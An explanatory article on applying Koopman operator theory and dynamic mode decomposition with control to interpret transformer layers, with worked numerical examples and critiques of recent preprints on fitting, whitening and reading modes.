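# Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition as tools for interpreting neural networks

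## What does it mean to treat a network's layers as steps in time?

Koopman analysis is a part of dynamical systems theory used to find quantities that change by a linear rule within a process that changes by a nonlinear one. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard algorithm for estimating those quantities from data, and engineers have applied it to fluid flow, power grids, epidemics and recordings of brain activity. Researchers have recently begun applying the same tools to neural networks, hoping to learn how a network gets from its input to its output. This literature is small and consists mostly of preprints.

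### The transformer as a recurrence

A neural network is a series of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own vector of activations, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Qwen2.5-3B, a fairly small open language model, the residual stream has 2,048 entries and passes through 36 layers.

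Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention goes first and brings in information from other token positions. Then comes the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right), which works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. In symbols:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell(x_\ell + a_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention output, and $m_\ell$ is the MLP block and the normalisation step before it. The bracket contains a sum because the MLP block takes the stream as input after the attention output has been added.

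A dynamical system is a state plus a rule that turns the present state into the next one. For a swinging pendulum, the state is an angle and a speed, and the rule comes from Newton's laws of motion. The formula above has the same form if we treat depth as time, as *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) does. In that paper, the residual stream is the state, and the attention write is a control input, a quantity that drives the state from outside, as a motor might drive the pendulum. The layer map, $F$, takes the state at one layer to the state at the next. Calling attention an outside input is a convention, because what it writes depends on $x_\ell$ itself as well as on the other positions. Most claims about this controlled version for transformers rest on that one preprint.

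Weinan E in 2017, and Ricky Chen and colleagues in 2018, had already treated depth as time by describing deep networks as step-by-step approximations to a differential equation. The Koopman papers add a particular way of analysing those steps.

A fluid obeys the same equations at every instant, but a transformer has different weights in every layer, so treating layers as time steps means the rule changes at each step. The run also ends after a few dozen steps. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) handles the changing rule by fitting a single linear operator to all the layers at once, with one operator per topic of the input text. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each layer its own operator. Pooling many runs makes up for the shortness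 of each one. Kayal and Dashti get 3,600 before-and-after pairs for each topic by running a hundred prompts through Qwen2.5-3B.

### Observables and the Koopman operator

An observable is any function that turns the state into a single number. One coordinate of the residual stream is an observable, and so is the square of that coordinate, or its cosine. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ acts on observables rather than on states. It takes an observable $g$ and returns a new one, whose value at $x$ is the value that $g$ will have one step later:

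$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x))$$

This operator is linear by definition, even when $F$ is nonlinear. For any two observables $g$ and $h$, applying the operator to $g + h$ gives the same result as applying it to each and adding the results. However, *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) notes that the method trades a finite-dimensional state space for an infinite-dimensional space of functions. For a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, that space contains all the functions one could compute from them.

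The gain is that linear operators have eigenvalues. An eigenfunction is an observable $\varphi$ that a step of the dynamics merely multiplies by a constant:

$$\varphi(F(x)) = \lambda\,\varphi(x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. After $t$ steps, the observable has been multiplied by $\lambda^t$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about a third of the original value remains after ten steps, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, about a thousandth. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the dynamics conserve the observable. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the size gives the growth or decay and the angle gives the rotation per step.

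Suppose now that one stacks several observables into a vector, $\Psi(x)$. Where the eigenfunctions suffice to express all of them, the vector splits into a sum:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_j \varphi_j(x)\, v_j$$

Each fixed vector $v_j$ is a mode, a pattern across the measured quantities that grows, shrinks or rotates at the rate $\lambda_j$. The eigenfunction $\varphi_j(x)$ measures how much of that pattern is present in the state $x$. Brunton and colleagues stress that modes and eigenfunctions are distinct. Given a matrix $A$ for the dynamics, the modes are its right eigenvectors ($Av = \lambda v$) and the eigenfunctions come from its left eigenvectors ($\xi^\top A = \lambda \xi^\top$, with $\varphi(x) = \xi^\top \Psi(x)$).

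It is impossible to compute with every possible function, so in practice one picks a finite list of functions, called the dictionary, and writes $\Psi(x)$ for their values at $x$. The dictionary is invariant if the next value of each function is a weighted sum of the present values of all the functions. A finite matrix then describes the step exactly, $\Psi(F(x)) = A\,\Psi(x)$. Dhor and Chen add a term for attention and write $\Psi(F(x,u)) = A\,\Psi(x) + Bu$, with $u$ as the control input. When the dictionary is not invariant, they fit $A$ and $B$ by least squares.

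Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems (roughly, frictionless mechanics), and John von Neumann and George Birkhoff soon used it in their proofs of the ergodic theorem. It remained mostly a tool of pure mathematics until Igor Mezić defined the decomposition into modes in 2005 and, with colleagues, extended the theory to systems that lose energy. Peter Schmid, who worked on fluid mechanics, devised DMD, which finds the matrix that best maps each recorded snapshot to the next and then computes its eigenvectors. His journal article appeared in 2010, but Clarence Rowley and colleagues had already shown in 2009 that his algorithm approximates Mezić's decomposition, which gave people a reason to trust a linear fit to a nonlinear flow. In 2015, Matthew Williams, Ioannis Kevrekidis and Rowley published extended DMD, which replaces the raw state with a dictionary of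 observables. Joshua Proctor and co-authors developed DMD with control, which gives known inputs their own matrix. Dhor and Chen's method for transformers, EDMDc, combines extended DMD with DMD with control.

DMD depends on which state follows which, whereas principal component analysis, the usual way to find the main directions in a set of activations, gives the same result even if the recorded states are shuffled. If DMD modes capture anything about a network that principal components miss, it must come from pairing each state with the next.

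### An example that works exactly

Take a system with two coordinates and the following rule:

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$$

The squared term makes the map nonlinear. Starting from $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the second coordinate takes the values 0, 1, 1.31, 1.31 and 1.19, then falls slowly towards zero. A single decay rate cannot produce this rise and fall.

Now add $x_1^2$ to the dictionary as a third observable. Its next value is $(0.9\,x_1)^2 = 0.81\,x_1^2$, which is a multiple of itself, so the list of three is closed and the step becomes a matrix:

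$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunction for 0.9 is $x_1$, and the eigenfunction for 0.81 is $x_1^2$. Brunton and colleagues show that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue is the product of the original two eigenvalues. This is why 0.81 is the square of 0.9.

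The eigenfunction for 0.5 has the form $x_2 - c\,x_1^2$, where the second term is needed because each step adds $x_1^2$ to $x_2$. One step turns this function into $0.5\,x_2 + (1 - 0.81c)\,x_1^2$, which is half of the original when $1 - 0.81c = -0.5c$. Solving gives $c = 1/0.31$, or about 3.226, so $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$ halves at every step from every starting point.

From the starting point above, $x_2$ after $t$ steps is $3.226\,(0.81^t - 0.5^t)$. The difference between a slow exponential decay and a fast one explains the hump.

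The example also shows that a mode can mislead when read without its eigenfunction. The mode identifies the variables in which an effect appears, but the effect may depend on a different variable. The mode for 0.81 is the vector $(0,\ 3.226,\ 1)$, whose largest entry is in the $x_2$ position, but its eigenfunction is $x_1^2$, so the amount of the mode present in a state depends only on $x_1$.

Brunton and colleagues work through a continuous-time relative of this system, with the same trick of adding the square.

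### Why most systems have no such dictionary

A finite dictionary worked here because the system was constructed so that $x_1$, the coordinate being squared, evolves linearly and does not depend on $x_2$. The approach fails when a coordinate's own update contains its square. Under the rule $x \to 0.9\,x + x^2$, the observable $x^2$ goes to $0.81\,x^2 + 1.8\,x^3 + x^4$. The dictionary must then include $x^3$ and $x^4$, whose next values contain powers up to $x^8$, and so on. Each step doubles the highest power, so no finite list of polynomials that includes $x$ is closed under the update. Brunton and colleagues describe the infinite case as typical of real problems and expect that dictionaries found in practice will be only approximately invariant.

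A more basic obstacle than runaway powers is that some systems cannot be made linear as a whole by any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Their example is the Duffing oscillator, a particle that moves without friction in a landscape with two valleys. It has three points of rest, one in each valley and one on the ridge between them, whereas a linear system has either one or infinitely many. Exact eigenfunctions still exist, but they can omit the information one wants. The particle's energy is an eigenfunction because it is conserved, but knowing the energy does not determine which valley the particle is in.

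A transformer layer is much harder to analyse than either of these. Its normalisation step divides the input vector by its length, and the layer then applies a nonlinear function in each of thousands of hidden units. There is no reason to expect a short list of observables to close under such a map. The models people fit to transformers are therefore approximations, and their quality has to be measured.

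Kayal and Dashti use the Koopman operator rather than the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's slopes at a given state. They argue that the Jacobian, though an easier linear approximation, is accurate only near that state and changes from input to input. Their DMD matrix is the single linear map that best fits all the transitions they recorded for a topic, so its modes describe how the model transforms that topic on average. Averaging makes it possible to compare topics, but it also smooths over any computation that happens on only a few inputs or in a single layer.

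### Other clocks

Depth is only one choice of time, and papers that share the word "Koopman" can be about quite different processes.

The most obvious alternative is to treat each token position as a step in time, so that the modes describe how a text unfolds. Kayal and Tsatsaronis did this in 2019, using a higher-order form of DMD to build sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence). In 2023, Akrout decomposed language models' embeddings along the sequence to detect drift and hallucination. Studies of recurrent networks, which apply the same map at every step, also treat position in the sequence as time.

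In a second body of work, the state is the network's full set of weights, and a time step is one training update or one epoch (a pass through the training data). In *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 1,000 epochs and computed eigenvalues from the history of its weights. After 50 epochs, the important eigenvalues lay near 0. As they included more of the run, eigenvalues gathered near 1, a sign that the system was settling at a fixed point. They also rebuilt the weights from the dominant modes and set the small rebuilt weights to zero. When they removed about 75 per cent of the weights this way at epoch 100, the training loss was comparable to that of the full network.

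*An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2021) connects this to an older, cruder method of pruning, which deletes the weights that are currently small. The mode with eigenvalue 1 forecasts where the weights will end up, so one can instead delete the weights that are small in the forecast. Near the end of training, the two methods matched on two image classifiers, as they should if the forecast is accurate. More surprisingly, in one of the classifiers, ResNet-20, they kept mostly the same weights (roughly 95 per cent or more in common) throughout the first ten epochs. Each epoch presents the data in a new order and so has its own map, so Redman and colleagues fitted every epoch separately.

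In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, the same group (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) later used Koopman eigenvalues to test whether two training runs are equivalent. Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. For systems settling to a stable fixed point, this holds exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues agree. The group checked the test on online mirror descent and online gradient descent, two optimisation algorithms with a known equivalence. When they shuffled the eigenvalues between the two, a quarter of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one, so the spectra were statistically indistinguishable. In the comparison with the bisection method, which is not equivalent to either, no shuffle gave a gap as large as the real one. They then trained networks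 with one hidden layer on MNIST and found that those with 5 hidden units had different spectra from those with 40, while those with 10 were closer to the 40-unit networks. The theory assumes a deterministic rule, but ordinary training is random, so they interpret their eigenvalues as describing average behaviour.

A recent review, *Koopman operator theory* (2026), presents the work on pruning and on equivalence as evidence that the Koopman spectrum is a natural invariant of training. That may be so, but it has little bearing on how a trained network processes a sentence. In Manojlović and colleagues' plots, an eigenvalue near 1 means that the weights have stopped changing. This is unrelated to whether the layers leave some quantity unchanged, which is what an eigenvalue near 1 means when layers are the time steps.

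The last kind of time step is one run of an entire language model. *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman, 2026) ignores the layers and treats the model as one function from prompts to responses. A composition operator generalises the Koopman operator to functions whose inputs and outputs lie in different spaces. Eigenvalues are then no longer meaningful, because an output cannot be a multiple of an input from a different space. Singular values replace them, measuring how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions.

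Chowdhury and colleagues took pools of 220 prompts for each of three tasks and collected responses from four small language models and from people. They used a separate embedding model to turn every prompt and response into a vector, reduced the vectors to their 25 main directions, and obtained the matrix by linear regression from prompt vectors to response vectors. The mean singular value was 0.78 for summarising, 0.71 for brainstorming and 0.69 for creative writing, against 0.32 when they paired prompts and responses at random. A linear map therefore captures some of the relationship between prompt and response, and more of it when the prompt constrains the answer more. However, the gap between the two open-ended tasks is small, and it nearly disappears with a smaller embedding model (0.707 against 0.706). Within each task, people and language models gave similar spectra, which suggests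 that the singular values reflect the task and the embedding more than the workings of any model. Since operators for successive functions multiply, one could in principle chain them to study a model that acts on its own output or on another model's. Chowdhury and colleagues leave this to future work, and their experiments so far cover only a single step from prompt to response.

### What would make a mode a feature

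When layers are treated as time steps, a fit yields a list of eigenvalues and modes. A mode is not necessarily a meaningful part of the network's computation, even if it is called a "feature". Chowdhury and colleagues use that word for any function from inputs to numbers, which makes every observable a feature. Kayal and Dashti describe each mode as a feature direction along which the model transforms its representations, so every mode is a feature too. Interpretability needs a narrower definition, in which a feature is a direction or function of the activations that represents something identifiable and that the network uses. Deciding whether a given mode meets this definition requires testing whether it is stable, whether it has an identifiable meaning, and whether it has a causal role in the computation.

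A stable mode reflects the network rather than the procedure that found it, so it should reappear when the model is fitted again on other prompts or with another reasonable dictionary. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, have had trouble with this kind of stability. Many researchers read the entries as features, but Dhor and Chen point to several studies in which changing the random seed or dictionary size led to materially different entries from the same activations. That instability is their main reason for turning to Koopman operators. Stable eigenvalues don't guarantee stable modes, because the modes are the eigenvectors. When two eigenvalues lie close together, a small change in the data can change their eigenvectors a lot while barely changing the eigenvalues.

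A mode has meaning only if the amount of it present tracks something a person can name, such as the language of the text or the name that should come next in a sentence. Even an exact eigenfunction may not do this. In the example above, $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$ is as stable and exact as an eigenfunction can be, but all we can say about it is that it halves at every step. Dhor and Chen make the same distinction between what is identifiable, meaning that one can recover it reliably from data, and what is legible.

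Whether the network uses a mode is the hardest thing to establish from recordings. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so anything an early layer writes stays there until a later layer writes over it. If no later layer reads or changes a direction, and it has no effect on the final output, its value stays the same from layer to layer. It then appears as a perfectly persistent observable, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a linear model predicts it perfectly. It could even correlate with the topic of the text, although the network would behave identically without it. Kayal and Dashti concede that their evidence is correlational and that they have not intervened on any of the directions they find. To test whether the network uses a mode, one has to change the amount of it in the middle of a run, hold the rest of the state fixed, and see whether the output changes as the fit predicts.

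## How is dynamic mode decomposition with control fitted to a transformer's activations?

Extended dynamic mode decomposition with control (EDMDc) is a linear regression followed by an eigendecomposition. The regression looks for the two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that come closest to satisfying

$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell$$

over many recorded passes through a layer. Here $\Psi(x_\ell)$ is the list of observables as the residual stream enters the layer, $\Psi(x_{\ell+1})$ is the same list as it leaves, and $u_\ell$ is what attention wrote in between. The eigenvectors of $A$ then give the modes. Most of the choices that could affect the answer come before the regression, in deciding what to record and which observables to use. The procedure below is the one Dhor and Chen followed.

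### Recording the samples

Each sample consists of the residual stream entering a layer, the attention output, and the residual stream leaving the layer, all at the same token position. The MLP block's output doesn't need to be recorded separately, because the fit has to account for its effect.

Dhor and Chen ran each model on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into sequences of 128 tokens, and saved triples at a sample of the token positions. They used these models:

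| Model | Developer | Layers | Entries in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | 12 | 768 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | 26 | 2,304 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Alibaba | 36 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-160M (three copies) | EleutherAI | 12 | 768 |

The three copies of Pythia were trained on the same data in the same order and differ only in their random starting weights. They serve as a control, since a method for comparing models should show that they are similar.

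The analysed layers are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. Most of the main results come from the middle layer, layer 6 in GPT-2 small and layer 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The largest fits at that layer used 399,974 samples for GPT-2 small and 106,660 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

The paper formally defines the estimator with the samples from every layer side by side in one matrix, but its experiments fit a separate $A$ and $B$ for each analysed layer, because each layer is a different map. The fit therefore never follows a token through more than one layer, and the samples can come in any order as long as each state stays with its own attention write and next state. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), a review of DMD methods, also sets up DMD with control from a collection of such triplets.

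### Choosing the observables

A matrix acting on the full residual stream of Qwen3-8B-Base would have almost 17 million entries. Dhor and Chen use far smaller dictionaries, with 32 observables for most measurements and 128 for their tests of one behaviour of GPT-2 small.

The dictionary has two parts. The first consists of the state's coordinates along the leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The second consists of random Fourier features, which are cosines of the form

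$$\psi(x) = \cos(\omega^\top x + b)$$

Each feature has its own vector $\omega$ and number $b$, which are drawn at random and then kept fixed. A single cosine has no particular meaning, but weighted sums of many can approximate a wide range of smooth functions.

The dictionary includes cosines because the state's coordinates alone would be invariant only if the layer itself were linear, which it is not. It is easy to add observables that look nonlinear but are nearly linear. One candidate was the set of principal directions of the states after the layer's normalisation step. On GPT-2, these had canonical correlations above 0.99 with the ordinary principal directions (a canonical correlation is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of one set of variables and a weighted sum of another), so they would have added almost nothing.

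The frequency of the cosines also matters. Cosines that oscillate too fast give similar states unrelated values. If they oscillate too slowly, each cosine is nearly constant across the data, and the regression can predict the next value almost perfectly by setting $A$ close to the identity matrix, even though the dictionary contains almost no information about the state. A low prediction error is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is good.

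Dhor and Chen fixed this setting at a value that suits residual streams of up to 2,304 entries and did not adjust it for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 4,096. The cosine features became unstable in that model's deepest layers. They left the setting alone because tuning it for each model until the predicted result appears would make the result depend on the analyst. That is a fair reason, but the numbers from those layers partly reflect a poor dictionary. They propose choosing the setting on a layer that is not used in the evaluation, which would avoid both problems, but they have not tried it.

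Another option is to learn the observables with a neural network. Iwata and Kawahara (2020), in *Neural Dynamic Mode Decomposition for End-to-End Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamics*, train the network so that forecasts made from the fitted eigenvalues and modes match the data. A second network transforms the control inputs, which Dhor and Chen leave unchanged. Learned observables may come closer to an invariant dictionary, but two training runs could produce different dictionaries, as happens with sparse autoencoders.

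### Whitening

The observables in a dictionary usually differ in size and overlap with one another. The Gram matrix records both:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(x)\,\Psi(x)^\top\right]$$

The diagonal of $G$ holds the mean square of each observable, and the other entries hold the mean products of pairs of observables. If $G$ has a very small eigenvalue, some weighted sum of the observables stays close to zero on all the data. The data then contain almost no information about how that sum evolves, so a little noise can cause a large error in $A$.

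Whitening replaces $\Psi$ with $T\Psi$, where the matrix $T$ makes the observables equal in size and uncorrelated. Perfect whitening would make every eigenvalue of $G$ equal to 1. In Dhor and Chen's measurements, the smallest eigenvalue was about 0.007 before whitening and between 0.68 and 0.84 after it. Their bound on the error in the eigenvalues divides by this number, so that factor in the bound improves about a hundredfold.

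Whitening does not change the eigenvalues of the fit. Applying $T$ to the observables at both ends of the layer turns the fitted matrix $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Whitening makes the arithmetic more accurate and comparisons between dictionaries fairer. It also changes the angles between eigenvectors, so any measurement of how far the modes are from perpendicular depends on the whitening as well as on the network.

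The same $T$ must be applied to both the layer's inputs and its outputs. If the outputs were whitened by their own covariance instead, the fitted matrix would consist of correlations and its eigenvalues could not exceed 1 in magnitude, so no mode could appear to grow.

*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* correctly uses the covariance of the inputs to whiten both inputs and outputs. But when it explains why training can succeed despite eigenvalues above 1, it mentions that whitening changes the sizes of the eigenvalues. Algebraically, this can happen in only two ways. One is that the method subtracts separate means from the inputs and outputs, which amounts to adding a constant term to the fit. The other is that there are fewer samples than dimensions, so many matrices fit the data equally well and the one the formula selects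 depends on the coordinates.

### Cutting down the attention write

The attention write $u$ has as many entries as the residual stream, so Dhor and Chen project it onto its 64 leading principal directions before fitting. They say that using all 4,096 entries would leave about 1.5 samples per parameter for Qwen3-8B-Base. At that ratio, a regression largely reproduces its own data, including the noise, and the resulting eigenvalues are not meaningful estimates.

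The ratio of 1.5 depends on how one counts. Each row of $A$ and $B$ is a separate regression with 4,128 coefficients, 32 for the observables and 4,096 for the entries of the control. The largest fit at layer 18 has 106,660 samples, or about 26 per coefficient, which is enough for a noisy but meaningful estimate. Projecting the control onto 64 directions leaves 96 coefficients, with about 1,100 samples for each. The projection clearly makes the fit more reliable, although the fit without it is not as poor as the ratio of 1.5 suggests.

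Projecting also discards information, and whether this matters depends on how concentrated the attention writes are. Dhor and Chen measure this with the effective rank, which is the total variance of the writes divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. It would be 4,096 if the writes varied equally in every direction, but it is 10.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base at the analysed layer.

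The writes are therefore far from evenly spread, but a low effective rank does not guarantee that 64 directions capture most of their variance. One large direction and 4,095 small, equal ones could also give 10.8, and the top 64 would then hold only about a tenth of the variance. The true distribution is probably much less extreme. Measuring the share of the variance that the 64 directions retain would be a more direct check. Even if that share is high, a discarded direction with little variance may still have a large effect on what the MLP block does next.

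### Solving for $A$ and $B$

The next step is to arrange the $M$ samples as the columns of three matrices. $X$ holds the observables at the layer's input, $Y$ holds the observables at its output, and $\Xi$ holds the projected attention writes. With $N$ observables and $p$ control directions, $X$ and $Y$ have $N$ rows and $\Xi$ has $p$. The fit minimises the sum of squared errors over all observables and samples:

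$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert Y - AX - B\,\Xi \rVert_F^2$$

Stacking $X$ on top of $\Xi$ turns this into an ordinary regression with a solution in one line:

$$[A,\ B] = Y Z^\dagger, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ \Xi \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals $Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}$ when no row of $Z$ is a weighted sum of the others. The first $N$ columns of the result are $A$, and the remaining $p$ are $B$. Dhor and Chen's general formula penalizes large coefficients, but they set the penalty to zero in every experiment.

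Iwata and Kawahara write out how to compute this with a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation $Z = U\Sigma V^\top$ in which $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. If $U_1$ contains the rows of $U$ that belong to the observables and $U_2$ those that belong to the controls, then

$$A = Y V \Sigma^{-1} U_1^\top, \qquad B = Y V \Sigma^{-1} U_2^\top$$

Discarding the smallest entries of $\Sigma$ gives a low-rank version of the fit, which is less sensitive to noise.

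### What happens if one leaves attention out

A layer whose state is a single number shows what the control term is for. Suppose that attention adds $u$ to the state and that the MLP block then adds a fifth of the total. The true rule is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2\,(x + u)$$

Take three samples, with $(x, u)$ equal to $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The next states are 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

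$$2A + B = 3.6, \qquad A + 2B = 3.6$$

The coefficients on the left are the sums of $x^2$, $xu$ and $u^2$ over the samples. The right-hand sides are the sums of $x$ times the next state and of $u$ times the next state, which are equal in this example. The solution is $A = B = 1.2$, which reproduces the true rule exactly.

Without the control term, the equation becomes $2A = 3.6$, so $A = 1.8$. In this fit the layer amplifies its state by 80 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Over ten steps with no input from attention, the true rule would multiply the state by about 6 and the wrong one by about 357.

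The error arises because the products $xu$ do not sum to zero over these samples. The multiple of $x$ that best predicts $u$ is $x/2$, so the fit adds half of the control's coefficient to the state's, giving 1.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.8. Likewise, with matrices, if $C$ is the matrix that best predicts the control from the observables, leaving out the control yields $A + BC$ instead of $A$. When the products of observables and controls sum to zero, $C$ is zero and leaving out the control does not change the estimate of $A$. For instance, the samples $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ give $A = 1.2$ with or without the control term. In a transformer, $C$ is not zero because attention computes its write partly from the state.

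Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014) introduced the extra term for this reason in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*. They warn that outside forcing corrupts both the dynamics and the modes that plain DMD recovers. One of their examples is an infectious disease during a mass vaccination campaign. If cases fall because people are getting vaccinated, a model with no term for vaccination will fit the decline as if the disease were dying out by itself.

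Including the control works only if it varies separately from the state. Suppose that $u$ had been half of $x$ in every sample. The next state would always be $1.8x$, and any $A$ and $B$ with $A + B/2 = 1.8$ would fit perfectly. The pseudo-inverse would choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $A = 1.44$ and $B = 0.72$, which is wrong even though its prediction error is zero. Dhor and Chen therefore assume that the attention writes vary in all $p$ directions, and they expect a sufficiently diverse set of texts to ensure this. That is necessary but not sufficient for separating the effects of the state and the control, because the control in this example varies along its only direction but always in proportion to the state.

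The control term is also an approximation, because it is linear. In the example, it is exact for the observable $x$. But for the observable $x^2$, the next value is $1.44\,(x^2 + 2xu + u^2)$, and the fit has no term for $xu$ or $u^2$. The cosines in the dictionary have the same problem, since the cosine of a sum is not a cosine of the state plus a multiple of the control. So even if the dictionary were perfect for a layer with attention switched off, the fit would leave some error with attention on.

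### From the matrix to the modes

An $N \times N$ matrix generally has $N$ eigenvalues, each with a right and a left eigenvector:

$$A v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \phi_k^\top A = \lambda_k \phi_k^\top$$

As before, the right eigenvector $v_k$ is the mode, and the left one gives its eigenfunction, $\varphi_k(x) = \phi_k^\top \Psi(x)$. One scales the vectors so that $\phi_k^\top v_k = 1$, while $\phi_j^\top v_k = 0$ whenever $j$ and $k$ differ. Together they form the spectral projector,

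$$\Pi_k = v_k \phi_k^\top$$

which takes a list of observables and returns the part of it that belongs to mode $k$. The projectors add up to the identity matrix, and $A$ is the sum of $\lambda_k \Pi_k$, so nothing gets lost or counted twice.

The exact three-observable example from the previous section, with observables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$, illustrates this. The eigenvalue 0.81 had mode $(0,\ 3.226,\ 1)$ and eigenfunction $x_1^2$, so its projector returns $(0,\ 3.226\,x_1^2,\ x_1^2)$. The projector for 0.5 returns $(0,\ x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2,\ 0)$, and the one for 0.9 returns $(x_1,\ 0,\ 0)$. The three parts add up to the original list. They split $x_2$ into $3.226\,x_1^2$, which shrinks by 19 per cent per step, and $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$, which halves at each step.

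With a control input, a mode no longer just shrinks or grows. Multiplying the fitted equation by $\phi_k^\top$ gives

$$\varphi_k(x_{\ell+1}) \approx \lambda_k\,\varphi_k(x_\ell) + \phi_k^\top B\,u_\ell$$

The layer multiplies the amount of the mode by $\lambda_k$, and attention then adds to or subtracts from the result. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that the amount would fall by a tenth in the fitted model if attention contributed nothing. Attention always contributes something in a running transformer, so the actual change may be different.

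Dhor and Chen call an eigenvalue together with its two eigenvectors and its projector a "Koopman circuit". Elsewhere in interpretability research, a circuit is a group of components found to carry out some task. A Koopman circuit is only an algebraic object, and every $N \times N$ matrix with a full set of eigenvectors has $N$ of them, even if the matrix was fitted to noise.

Some of the eigenvalues are complex. For a matrix of real numbers, these come in pairs, and the two modes of a pair together describe a rotation in a plane. Neither mode corresponds to a real direction by itself, so Dhor and Chen always keep or remove both together.

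### Getting back to the residual stream

A fitted mode is a list of $N$ numbers, one per observable. Some of them refer to cosines, so the mode is not yet a direction in the residual stream, and one can't add it to the activations or remove it from them. Getting there takes a second regression, which predicts the state from the observables:

$$x - \mu \approx R^\top \Psi(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state and $R$ is a fitted matrix with one row per observable. Each mode then has a counterpart in the residual stream, $\xi_k = R^\top v_k$, and the state is approximately a sum of these directions, each weighted by its eigenfunction:

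$$x - \mu \approx \sum_k \varphi_k(x)\,\xi_k$$

Inverting the projection onto the dictionary's principal directions would be quicker, but it works only for dictionaries with such a linear part. The fitted version also works when the observables come from a sparse autoencoder, so the same tests can be run on both kinds of dictionary.

On GPT-2 small, with 128 observables, the median error of this reconstruction was 23.1 per cent of the size of the state, measured on states not used to fit the regression. This seems accurate enough for comparing modes with other directions. Dhor and Chen rightly treat accurate reconstruction as a precondition for their other results, because a poor map back to the state would make useful modes look useless.

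The number of observables also sets a limit that more data can't remove. The directions $\xi_k$ are all weighted sums of the rows of $R$, so 128 observables can describe at most 128 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and 32 observables can describe at most 32 of Qwen3-8B-Base's 4,096. Because the linear part of the dictionary consists of the leading principal components, these will mostly be directions in which the activations vary a lot. A computation in directions of the residual stream that vary little may not show up in any mode.

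### Simpler versions of the fit

Kayal and Dashti do without both the control and the dictionary. Their observables are just the entries of the residual stream. Even with the transitions from all layers pooled, each topic in Qwen2.5-3B has fewer than two samples per coefficient, so they too have to shrink the problem. They take the singular value decomposition of the input states, keep the 100 largest components, $X \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$, and compute a matrix of only 100 rows and columns:

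$$\tilde{A} = U_r^\top Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1}$$

The eigenvectors of this small matrix convert directly into directions in the residual stream, with no need for a second regression.

They tested whether nonlinear observables would help by using kernel DMD, which replaces the state with its similarities to the recorded states. They tried ten combinations of settings on five topics. The best had an average error of 0.64 in predicting the next state, compared with 0.190 for the linear fit. This is good evidence against replacing the state in this way, but it is less informative about Dhor and Chen's dictionary, which includes linear coordinates as well as the cosines.

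By the rule from the one-number example, a fit that leaves out attention, like Kayal and Dashti's, finds $A + BC$, which includes whatever part of the attention write the state predicts. This matrix is useful for describing how a state at one layer typically relates to the state at the next when attention behaves as usual. EDMDc estimates $A$, which describes how the layer would treat a change in the state if the attention write stayed the same. The two kinds of fit can give different eigenvalues for the same layer of the same model, so it makes little sense to compare eigenvalues across them.

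Using one matrix for all layers makes topics comparable and yields dozens of samples per prompt instead of one. However, the matrix describes an average layer, which may not resemble any real layer.

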